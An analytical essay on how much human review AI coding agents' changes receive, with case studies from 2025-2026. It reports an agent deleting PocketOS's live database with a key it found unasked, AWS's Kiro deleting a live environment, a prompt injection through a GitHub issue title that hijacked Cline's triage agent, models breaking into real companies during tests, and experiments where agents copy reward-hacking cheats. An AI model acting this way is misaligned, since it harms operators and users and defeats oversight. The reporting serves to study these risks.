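Agent use has spread since these figures were collected. Anthropic reported in a 2026 analysis that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. *When AI builds itself* reports that GitHub received about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year at that rate. The count includes people's work as well as agents', and it doesn't show how important the work was.

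### Agents that start work without being asked

Some agents now start work without a person asking, whereas until recently someone had to want a papercut fixed enough to ask an agent to do it. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent that starts work when a monitoring system raises an alert. The agent reads the system's logs, looks for the cause, writes an incident report and sometimes writes a fix. It can't install the fix itself, so a separate process involving another agent and a human reviewer handles that.

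Clinton says that more than half of Anthropic's code now reaches the shared repository through Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the workplace messaging service Slack. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) puts the share at 65% for that team's product pull requests. People still direct much of this work, so these figures don't show how often Claude acts unprompted.

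That may soon become normal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the stages of AI adoption described by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In the fourth stage, Claude starts most of the agents and people step in only when something looks wrong. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third stage, moving towards the fourth.

A person who asks for a fix usually knows what is wrong and what the result should look like. When an agent finds the problem and writes the fix, the reviewer may be the first person to think about either. Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that understanding a change was the hardest part of reviewing it, and the reviewer of an agent's fix can't ask a colleague why it was needed. However, an agent that has just read the logs may explain its reasons more fully than a busy engineer would.

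### The case for letting agents clear the backlog

Leaving small jobs undone is also risky. Knight Capital put off removing unused code and Microsoft put off replacing an old signing key, and both delays led to serious harm. Companies have much less reason to put off such work when an agent can do it cheaply.

*When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, at about four fixes a week. That is one engineer's guess. A company probably wouldn't assign someone to that work for four years. Anthropic doesn't say how closely anyone read the fixes, but the fall in errors suggests that most of them worked.

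Data on security flaws strengthen the argument. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software during the first weeks of its Glasswing project, and that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported on a critical review of the project by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% were marked as fixed, though some of the reports may have been recent.

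Agents could write many of the missing fixes, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept them. A volunteer who can't keep up with reports of flaws will struggle to review thousands of patches. The maintainer of xz was also struggling to keep up when he accepted help from the person who later planted a backdoor in it.

Fixes can also do harm, as an attempt to silence a few warnings in Debian did in 2006. Under the earlier illustrative figures for low-priority code, each change has an expected loss of 0.95 units, so a minor fix is worthwhile if leaving the problem alone would do more harm than that. If a mistake could do 1,000 units of harm instead of 20, the threshold rises to 47.5. The case for clearing the backlog with little review is therefore strong for software that few people rely on, but much weaker for an encryption library.

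Agents also create new things to maintain. Anthropic's staff used Claude to clean up old code and to build tools they would otherwise have done without. Non-technical employees now build apps too, and Clinton says automatic prompts steer them towards a shared company platform so that their apps don't become shadow IT. This resembles the compromise Klotz and colleagues described.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

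*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular public GitHub repositories, those with at least 100 stars. Of these pull requests, 61.38% had no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by other agents. People visibly took part in reviewing only about 16%.

In repositories for which the study had both agents' and people's pull requests, 28.92% of agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 34.52% of people's. The table shows who reviewed the changes in each group, with percentages calculated from the study's counts.

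| | Agents' changes, all repositories | Agents' changes, shared repositories | People's changes, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by agents | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by agents and people | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Reviewed only by people | 4% | 6% | 17% |

The results differ because they come from different kinds of repositories. About 74% of the 23,980 agent changes outside the shared repositories had no recorded review, more than twice the rate for agent changes inside them. Within the shared repositories, the rates for agents and people differed by less than six percentage points.

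Duma and colleagues did not test why the repositories differ. One likely reason is that many of the others belong to people who work with an agent and have no colleague to review its work. If so, the 61% figure mostly reflects where agents are used and is poor evidence that teams hold agents to a lower standard than people. The shared repositories give the fairer comparison, although even there the researchers did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

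In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of people's. But among the changes that had a review, only 8.08% of agents' changes had only human reviewers, compared with 25.21% of people's. About 26% of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's changes. Someone who gives such an instruction has noticed a problem but may not have read the code.

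Excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so they overstate how much people said about the code.

The study could also understate review. Someone can read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, and Duma and colleagues had to count that as no review. Their data also include pull requests that nobody merged. If a team ignored one of these, it went unreviewed, but it can't harm the shared code.

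Many changes reviewed only by machines also never get merged. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests written by agents, found that projects merged 45.20% of those with only automated reviewers and 68.37% of those with only human ones. People may choose to review the changes they already want, and the study found that automated reviewers often produced comments of little use, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that automated review was stricter.

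### Review coverage over time

The share of agents' changes that people review seems to have risen quickly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the history of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. They counted only merged changes, which makes their figures more relevant to the risk. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent changes had no human review. By February 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the stable figure of about 14% for people's changes.

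Projects also began to take longer to merge agents' changes. The median time was about 20 minutes in May 2025 and two or three hours by early 2026. For people's changes, the median rose from about five hours to eight. A longer wait doesn't prove that anyone read more carefully, but 20 minutes gives a colleague little time to notice and read a request.

It is less clear who did the reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the shares for each project and averaged them over the whole period, so large projects did not dominate the results.

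| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The first row is higher than 12% and 14% partly because it weights small and large projects equally. For agents' changes, it also includes the early months, when most of those changes had no review.

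For an agent's change, "the author" in the table is the person who told the agent to write it. If that person counts as the author and the agent as a tool, someone else took part in reviewing 25% of agents' changes, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent counts as the author, its user is an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents' changes rises to 66%. Whether independent review has become much less common or more common therefore depends on who counts as the author.

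The user did not write the code, so they can spot mistakes the agent missed. But they also chose the task, want it finished, and may share the agent's misunderstanding of what it required. For a small tool that only the user wanted, there may be nobody else with a reason to review the code.

More reviews don't necessarily mean more careful ones. Half of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time and commented less. This could happen even as reviews become more common, if projects increasingly ask for them while each reviewer gradually becomes less strict.

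Some evidence suggests that people put extra effort into reviewing agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. The analysis covers only changes that people discussed, so it can't show what happened to the ones they ignored.

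### People who submit hundreds of changes

Bodkin and colleagues studied the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters up to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. Throughout the study, about 80% of changes without detectable AI use were reviewed. The rate was typically lower for changes with detectable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

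The 8.1-point gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. A few people who submit many AI-written changes and get less review could explain this. Suppose nine people each submit ten AI-written changes and reviewers look at 80% of them, while a tenth person submits 100 and reviewers look at 60%. Reviewers have then looked at 69% of all the changes, but the average rate per person is 78%. If a similar imbalance caused the gap, the typical person who uses AI gets as much review as anyone else.

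Any change can introduce an attack or a serious mistake, so the unweighted rate is the better guide to how much code goes unreviewed. The weighted rate is more useful for deciding what to do about it, and suggests that a team should look first at its most prolific contributors, whatever tools they use.

Bodkin and colleagues separately analysed 42 accounts that each had at least 300 merged changes in a single quarter, or about five every working day. They called these accounts "fleet operators" because such accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk. Reviewers looked at less than 30% of the fleet operators' changes. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the median share reviewed was about 40%, compared with roughly 50% for such accounts in early 2024.

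These figures are weaker evidence about agents than the name "fleet operators" suggests. The researchers defined fleet operators by number of changes, not AI use, so some may run older automation that updates version numbers or copies files, and those changes may need little review. The rate was already low in early 2024, so people were skipping review of many bulk changes before coding agents were common.

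Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. At the same time, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code, or about 2.8 times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. The figures are therefore consistent with people doing roughly as much reviewing as in 2024.

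Some AI developers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One person's remark can't show how common this is, but it describes private, experimental work that studies of public repositories can't cover.

### Do agents' low-priority changes get less review?

None of these studies sorted changes by priority. The closest evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who compared types of change in projects that merged some changes without review. People had not reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The unreviewed share of people's own changes varied much less, from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to the automated checks.

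Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. This fits the earlier finding by Spadini and colleagues that reviewers gave test files lower priority when they also had production code to read. It also bears on low-priority work, since tests and refactoring are common examples of jobs people put off. But some tests are urgent, such as those for a payment system, and a bug fix may address only a minor annoyance. Some projects may also use agents to write tests in bulk and merge them under a blanket rule, which would raise the figure without anyone judging the individual changes.

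Reviewers seem to be more careful when a change is obviously about security. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related changes, about 4% of the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied. Most were supporting work such as tests, documentation, safer settings and better error handling. Projects merged a smaller share of the security-related changes than of other agent changes and took longer to decide on them.

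Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny, although a request can also take longer because nobody has started reviewing it. They found the changes by searching titles and descriptions for security terms and then checking the results by hand, so their sample would not include a change that affects security without mentioning it. The search might well miss a change like Debian's in 2006, and a reviewer might well mistake it for routine tidying.

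The claim that low-priority agent work gets especially little review is therefore an inference from what Anthropic's staff said about delegating low-stakes tasks, the high share of agents' tests and refactoring that nobody reviewed, and older studies in which people discussed tests and build files less than other code. The strongest evidence against it is that teams now seem to review about the same share of agents' merged changes as of people's. If low-priority work makes up much of what agents submit, many low-priority changes must be getting at least a brief look.

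Public repositories probably overstate how much agent work people review, because they leave out internal company dashboards and exploratory scripts on laptops. Private companies also set their own review rules. Anthropic, for instance, reserves human review for regulated or critical code and relies mainly on automated reviewers elsewhere. Whoever classifies the code therefore decides which changes a person will read, though this may be a sensible use of people's time.

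A company could test the inference with records it may already have. Many pull requests refer to an issue tracker entry, which often includes a priority. The company could compare how often someone other than the requester reviewed P0 and P4 changes, and how long the reviewers spent on each. It would also need to record the reach of each piece of software. Changes that an agent started on its own might have no tracker entry, so the company would have to count those separately.

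## Failures and attacks through little-reviewed agent work, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026, apps built with AI had exposed private data, and agents had deleted parts of live systems. An attacker had also published an altered program after an agent that sorted bug reports for the coding-tool company Cline left the company's keys accessible to outsiders. Few of the known cases clearly involve low-priority work that an agent did and nobody reviewed. The Cline case comes closest. The others fit only part of that description, but low-priority work could fail in the same ways.

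### Private data in public apps

AI app builders such as Lovable, Base44 and Replit turn a written description into a working web app, a practice often called vibe coding. The user doesn't have to read any code, and the builder can put the app online immediately. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, marketing teams adopted these tools to avoid waiting for engineers. An advertising campaign planner can make a reporting tool in an afternoon.

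In May 2026 the Israeli security company RedAccess announced that it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Reports differ on how many exposed sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that about 5,000 held sensitive corporate data. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* described the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security, close to 2,000 of which seemed to reveal private data. The lower figure is safer, since The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), a later summary of the company's findings, also gives just over 2,000 with sensitive data.

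Those 2,000 apps are about 0.5% of the 380,000, but this isn't a failure rate, because many of the 380,000 were probably ordinary public websites and the total excludes apps their owners had kept private.

The apps were easy to find because all four companies let users host apps on the company's own domain, so the web addresses of each company's apps share an ending. RedAccess searched Google and Bing for those endings together with other search terms. An app that its builder had shown only to a few colleagues could turn up in a stranger's search results. Some of the apps asked visitors to sign in but accepted any email address. Dor Zvi, the head of RedAccess, told WIRED that others would have let a visitor become an administrator and remove the existing administrators.

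Default settings made such mistakes more likely. On some of the tools, according to Axios, an app was public unless its builder changed the setting. An app whose builder never thought about privacy would therefore be open to the world. When an app is wrongly private, visitors complain that they can't open it, but a wrongly public app still works for everyone who is supposed to use it, so nobody has a reason to check the setting.

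The companies mostly blamed their users. Replit said it was "expected behavior" for public apps to be accessible, and that people could change the setting with one click. Wix, which owns Base44, said users had to deliberately turn off Base44's access controls, so the default may not explain the exposed Base44 apps. Zvi compared the problem to earlier leaks from Amazon's cloud storage, in which customers had chosen the wrong settings but many security experts also blamed Amazon for making the settings confusing.

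RedAccess came across the apps while researching "shadow AI", employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, for its customers. It sells security to companies, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Axios independently verified several exposed apps, including one with internal financial information for a Brazilian bank and one with a British cabinet supplier's conversations with its customers. WIRED confirmed that several apps were online but not that the data in them was real. Wix said that two of the examples looked like test sites or contained AI-generated data. RedAccess says that the owners of a few dozen apps confirmed the exposure. Real leaks clearly happened, but the figure of 2,000 depends largely on how the data looked to RedAccess.

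AI tools made all of these apps, and Zvi says such apps skip companies' usual security checks. RedAccess didn't record how much anyone wanted each app. One helped a couple plan a holiday in Belgium, while another held a hospital's staff schedules and summaries of doctors' conversations with patients. The apps resemble the spreadsheets that staff built in earlier decades, but they start out on the web, while a spreadsheet usually starts out on someone's computer. A reviewer could have caught many of the exposures without reading any code, by opening the app in a browser that wasn't logged in.

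### Flaws in the code

An app with the right privacy settings can still be unsafe. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that in 2025 the security company Escape.tech scanned 5,600 vibe-coded apps and found more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities, 400 exposed secrets such as passwords and keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data. That averages about one high-impact vulnerability for every three apps, but if the vulnerabilities cluster in badly made apps, far fewer than a third of apps have one.

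The scan is evidence of what happens when people publish software without a security review. It doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because it covered only vibe-coded apps. Amateurs who built the same apps by hand might have done worse, and professional engineers might have done better with the same tools. The models behind app builders have also improved since 2025.

Shadow AI Watch links the scan to a wider trend. In security tests by the company CyberCX, flaws in applications rose from 14.4% of all findings in 2023 to 21.1% in 2025. AI-written apps may have contributed, but the share could also have risen because testers looked at more applications or because other kinds of flaw became rarer. Insecure design accounted for almost 60% of the severe flaws in web applications. A design flaw, such as letting every user see every record, can be hard to spot in review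 because each line of code does what its author intended.

### Agents that damaged live systems

An agent with access to a live system can do damage without proposing any change for review.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account four people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

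Amazon disputes this account. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and says any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption. Only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, stopped working, and only in one region. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false".

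The two accounts of the December outage are closer than their language suggests, since both describe an engineer or agent with too much access and no second check. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The accounts differ on whether the agent's choice mattered. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have hesitated. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and one outage can't show whether they are.

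According to the Financial Times, an agent caused this outage and nobody reviewed its decision. Neither side says what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, so it isn't clear whether the task was low-priority. The outage may have done so little harm because Cost Explorer is a reporting tool, and customers' websites can run without it.

The task was more clearly minor at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and found that its login details didn't match. Nobody had asked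 it to solve this, but it looked for a solution and found a key in an unrelated file.

Someone had created the key to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's customers, but it also worked for every other operation, including deletion, at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data, apparently to fix the mismatch.

Some of this account comes from a "confession" the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that such explanations can be unreliable, since a model may produce a plausible story about its own behaviour. Crane also had reason to stress the failings of Cursor and Railway rather than his own company's. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge.

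PocketOS fits the pattern well. An agent was doing a routine job, and nobody approved the deletion. Like Microsoft's old test application, the test environment seemed harmless but offered a way into the live system. Reviewing the agent's finished code would have been too late to prevent the loss. A reviewer could have prevented it when PocketOS created the key by asking what else the key could do.

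### An attack on an agent that sorted bug reports

Popular software projects constantly receive bug reports and requests, which GitHub calls issues. Someone has to label them, spot duplicates and ask for missing details. This work is useful but dull, so it is an obvious job for an agent. An agent that does it regularly reads text written by strangers.

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers install on their computers. On December 21, 2025, it set up a workflow that used Claude to automatically read and sort new GitHub issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that Claude could run commands on the temporary machine it ran on. An attacker could therefore carry out a prompt injection by writing an issue title that Claude would treat as an instruction.

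Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text. If the developer writes "label this bug report" and the report describes a crash on large files, the model can easily tell the two apart. But if the report contains something that looks like a further instruction, the model may follow it, and a clever attacker can word the text so that it does. Log4Shell also turned a stranger's text into commands, but Log4j's developers could switch off the feature responsible. An agent's developers can't do the same, because acting on text is the main thing an agent does.

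Cline had allowed the agent to read code and edit issues on GitHub, but not to change code. However, the agent's workflow shared temporary storage with the workflow that published a new version of Cline every night and held the publishing keys. Despite the agent's limited permissions, an attacker who took control of it could tamper with files in that storage, wait for the nightly workflow to use them, and obtain the keys.

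The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing about it until he published his findings on February 9. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. It deleted the wrong key for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one working. Staff had checked a page of the company's active keys and seen none, but that page didn't show the exposed key.

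Eight days later, someone used the key to publish an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on users' computers. Cline withdrew the altered version after about eight hours. By then it had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to a grith.ai blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Some of these downloads were probably repeat or automatic, so the number of people affected may be lower.

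Cline says that the added software was harmless and that nobody took user data. But the blog post describes OpenClaw as an agent "with full system access", and few people would want such software installed without their request. The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to publish. The same key could have let them send malicious code to the same computers.

An agent did the low-priority chore of sorting issues, and nobody had to approve each of its actions. Cline doesn't say whether a person or an agent wrote the workflow's settings, or whether anyone reviewed them. Its code review seems to have worked normally. Cline checked every change to its main code from the period and found that each came from an authorised team member or from an outsider whose change the team had reviewed. Code review didn't prevent the attack because the attack didn't depend on merging any changes.

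Teams may therefore need to review what an agent can read and do before they turn it on, as well as the work it produces. Cline says future automation of this kind will have read-only access and will not be able to run commands. It has also replaced its permanent npm keys with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run. The tj-actions attackers in 2025 also used a helper with a trivial job to reach valuable keys, but they had to alter its code first, whereas at Cline a stranger only had to file a bug report.

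### Business software that agents can probe cheaply

Attackers can use agents too. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

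Anthropic, which had invited outside researchers to look for weaknesses, confirmed that Cathedral got into a limited set of systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

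Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the testing programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so a dramatic result helps its business, while Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look minor.

The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, to read the draft report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, says he considered the findings significant. He thought almost every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

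The software involved came from outside suppliers, and Anthropic's staff needed it for their work, so it wasn't low-priority in the usual sense. No one has said that agents wrote it. The case is relevant because Cathedral's agents got in through peripheral systems and didn't breach the well-defended part of the company. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software directly. The 12-hour figure doesn't include those days.

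Obscurity used to give small internal tools some protection, because examining them wasn't worth a skilled attacker's time. Cheap agents weaken that protection. As an illustration, if a day spent probing a little-known tool has a 1% chance of finding something worth $10,000 to an attacker, that day is worth $100 on average. Paying an expert $1,000 for the day would lose money, but running an agent for $50 would make a profit. A company can use the same agents to test its own tools first.

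Criminals already seem to be attacking on this scale. Yildirim cites reports that one Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100 of them. It is unclear how much data the hacker took.

### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

A model acting against its developers would face the fewest obstacles where nobody reads its work. Serious incidents can go unnoticed there even if the model has no such aim. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had set models to break into software made for testing their skills, and that the models had three times broken into real companies instead. Neither Anthropic nor the three companies noticed at the time. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

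Safety testing isn't low-priority work, and the models had been told to break into something, so these cases are poor evidence that models have harmful goals. They do show that recording what agents do isn't enough if nobody looks at the records.

Agents can also learn reward hacking from each other's work, which means getting a good score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it took part in. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. One way to cheat was to write code that recognised the faulty test and returned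 the wrong answer needed to pass it.

In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually marked code as accepted or rejected based on whether it passed the visible tests. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
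|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

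Vaid offers two explanations: the mark of acceptance may act as permission, and the teammate's code shows the agent a method that works. Evidence supports both. When lone agents saw no cheat but read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. Many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which can't have looked like permission.

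The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. When only machines check the work, rejecting a bad change keeps it out of the shared code, but other agents may still imitate the rejected version if it stays where they can read it.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw one. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. The ranking may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. A team can't assume that a model that was honest alone will be honest among other agents.

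The spread also had limits. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents who had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

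In Vaid's experiments, only automated checks or another agent had judged the agent-made code, but the tasks were not assigned priorities, so applying the results to low-priority work is an inference. The problem could plausibly start with agents' changes to tests, which Agarwal and colleagues found people often leave unreviewed. If an agent writes a faulty test and another agent cheats to pass it, the automated checks will accept both changes, and the cheat will stay in the repository for later agents to read.

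How much this matters depends on how often the first cheat appears. Vaid planted it in most of the experiments, and the tests were deliberately faulty. Most tests in real projects are presumably correct, so agents have fewer reasons to cheat. Nobody has yet measured how often agents cheat in code that people don't read.

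## Review by machine and review graded by risk, 2026

In 2026 several software companies stopped requiring a person to read every change. AI reviewers now read most of their changes, and people concentrate on the ones that seem risky. Low-priority work could benefit most, since an AI reviewer can read changes no person would have found time for. But its safety then depends on what AI reviewers miss and how a company decides which changes are risky.

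### How the Claude Code team cut back human review

The Claude Code team once had people review everything. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Claude now handles style, bugs and tests, while people review changes that need their expertise, such as those to security-sensitive code. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on the team, described the method to Willison in July 2026. Wu said the change had taken more than six months.

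1. An automated reviewer built on Claude read every pull request, and at first people reviewed them all too.
2. When the automated reviewer seemed to catch every problem in changes to certain files, people stopped reviewing changes to those files. Claude alone now reviews a growing share of changes to what Wu calls the "outer layers" of the product.
3. The core of the product kept its code owners, who still read and approve every change to it. One protected part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives to the model.
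4. When a change causes an incident, the team works out how the automated reviewer could have caught it and adds the change to a set of tests. The team runs these tests again whenever it alters the reviewer or switches to a new model.

Extending trust to an automated reviewer a few files at a time is safer than switching all at once, because a failure affects only part of the code. But the team can check the reviewer only against problems that people have found, and even a perfect record can be luck. A reviewer that misses 5% of problems would still have about an 8% chance of catching 50 out of 50 (0.95⁵⁰). Once people stop reading changes to those files, they also stop finding the problems the reviewer misses.

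The tests built from past incidents partly make up for this. They work best for software that people use every day, because someone notices when it fails. If a little-used internal tool exposes a password for a year and nobody notices, the team has no incident to build a test from.

### What AI reviewers find in small changes

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a version of the reviewer for customers in March. Several agents searched each pull request for bugs at the same time, filtered out false alarms, and ranked the remaining findings by severity. Anthropic reported that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% when it used the reviewer. The product could not approve changes, and Anthropic described approval as "still a human call".

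| Size of change | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Small changes had more findings per line than large ones. Changes of under 50 lines averaged 0.5 findings, which is more than 10 per 1,000 lines, while large changes had fewer than 7.5 per 1,000. The reviewer may have missed more in the large changes. Still, nearly a third of the small changes had at least one finding, so a change's small size is a poor reason to skip reviewing it.

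In one case, a one-line edit to a live service looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The reviewer marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the service's check on who its users are. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone. Intercom, which makes customer service software, describes a similar case in *AI is approving our pull requests*. Its reviewer objected to a one-line wording change, and staff assumed the objection was a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

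Many papercut fixes look like these two changes. A person can read one line in seconds, but the danger is in the other code it affects, which few people would search for before approving a minor fix. An agent can search for that code every time, but Anthropic's product gives trivial changes only a "lightweight pass", so a dangerous fix that looks trivial may get a less thorough check.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the findings in small changes were serious, or how many bugs the reviewer missed. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they may have left other incorrect findings unmarked.

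### Letting the machine approve changes

Other companies let an AI reviewer approve code changes. Cloudflare describes one such system in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), and Adams, Banga and colleagues describe another, called RADAR, in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).

| | What the system can do | What decides how much review a change gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Approve a change or block it | Size, number of files, and whether the file paths sound security-related |
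| Intercom | Approve a change with no human reviewer | Size, complexity and scope; it refuses to approve large changes |
| Meta | Approve and merge a change with no human reviewer | Who or what wrote it, its predicted risk, and which code it affects |

At Cloudflare, up to seven AI reviewers check a proposed change, each for one kind of problem, and another agent combines their findings. A critical problem blocks the change, but a single warning usually doesn't. A person can override the system by commenting "break glass", which happened in 0.6% of 48,095 proposed changes in the first month. That suggests the system rarely obstructed developers, although Cloudflare had set it to lean towards approval.

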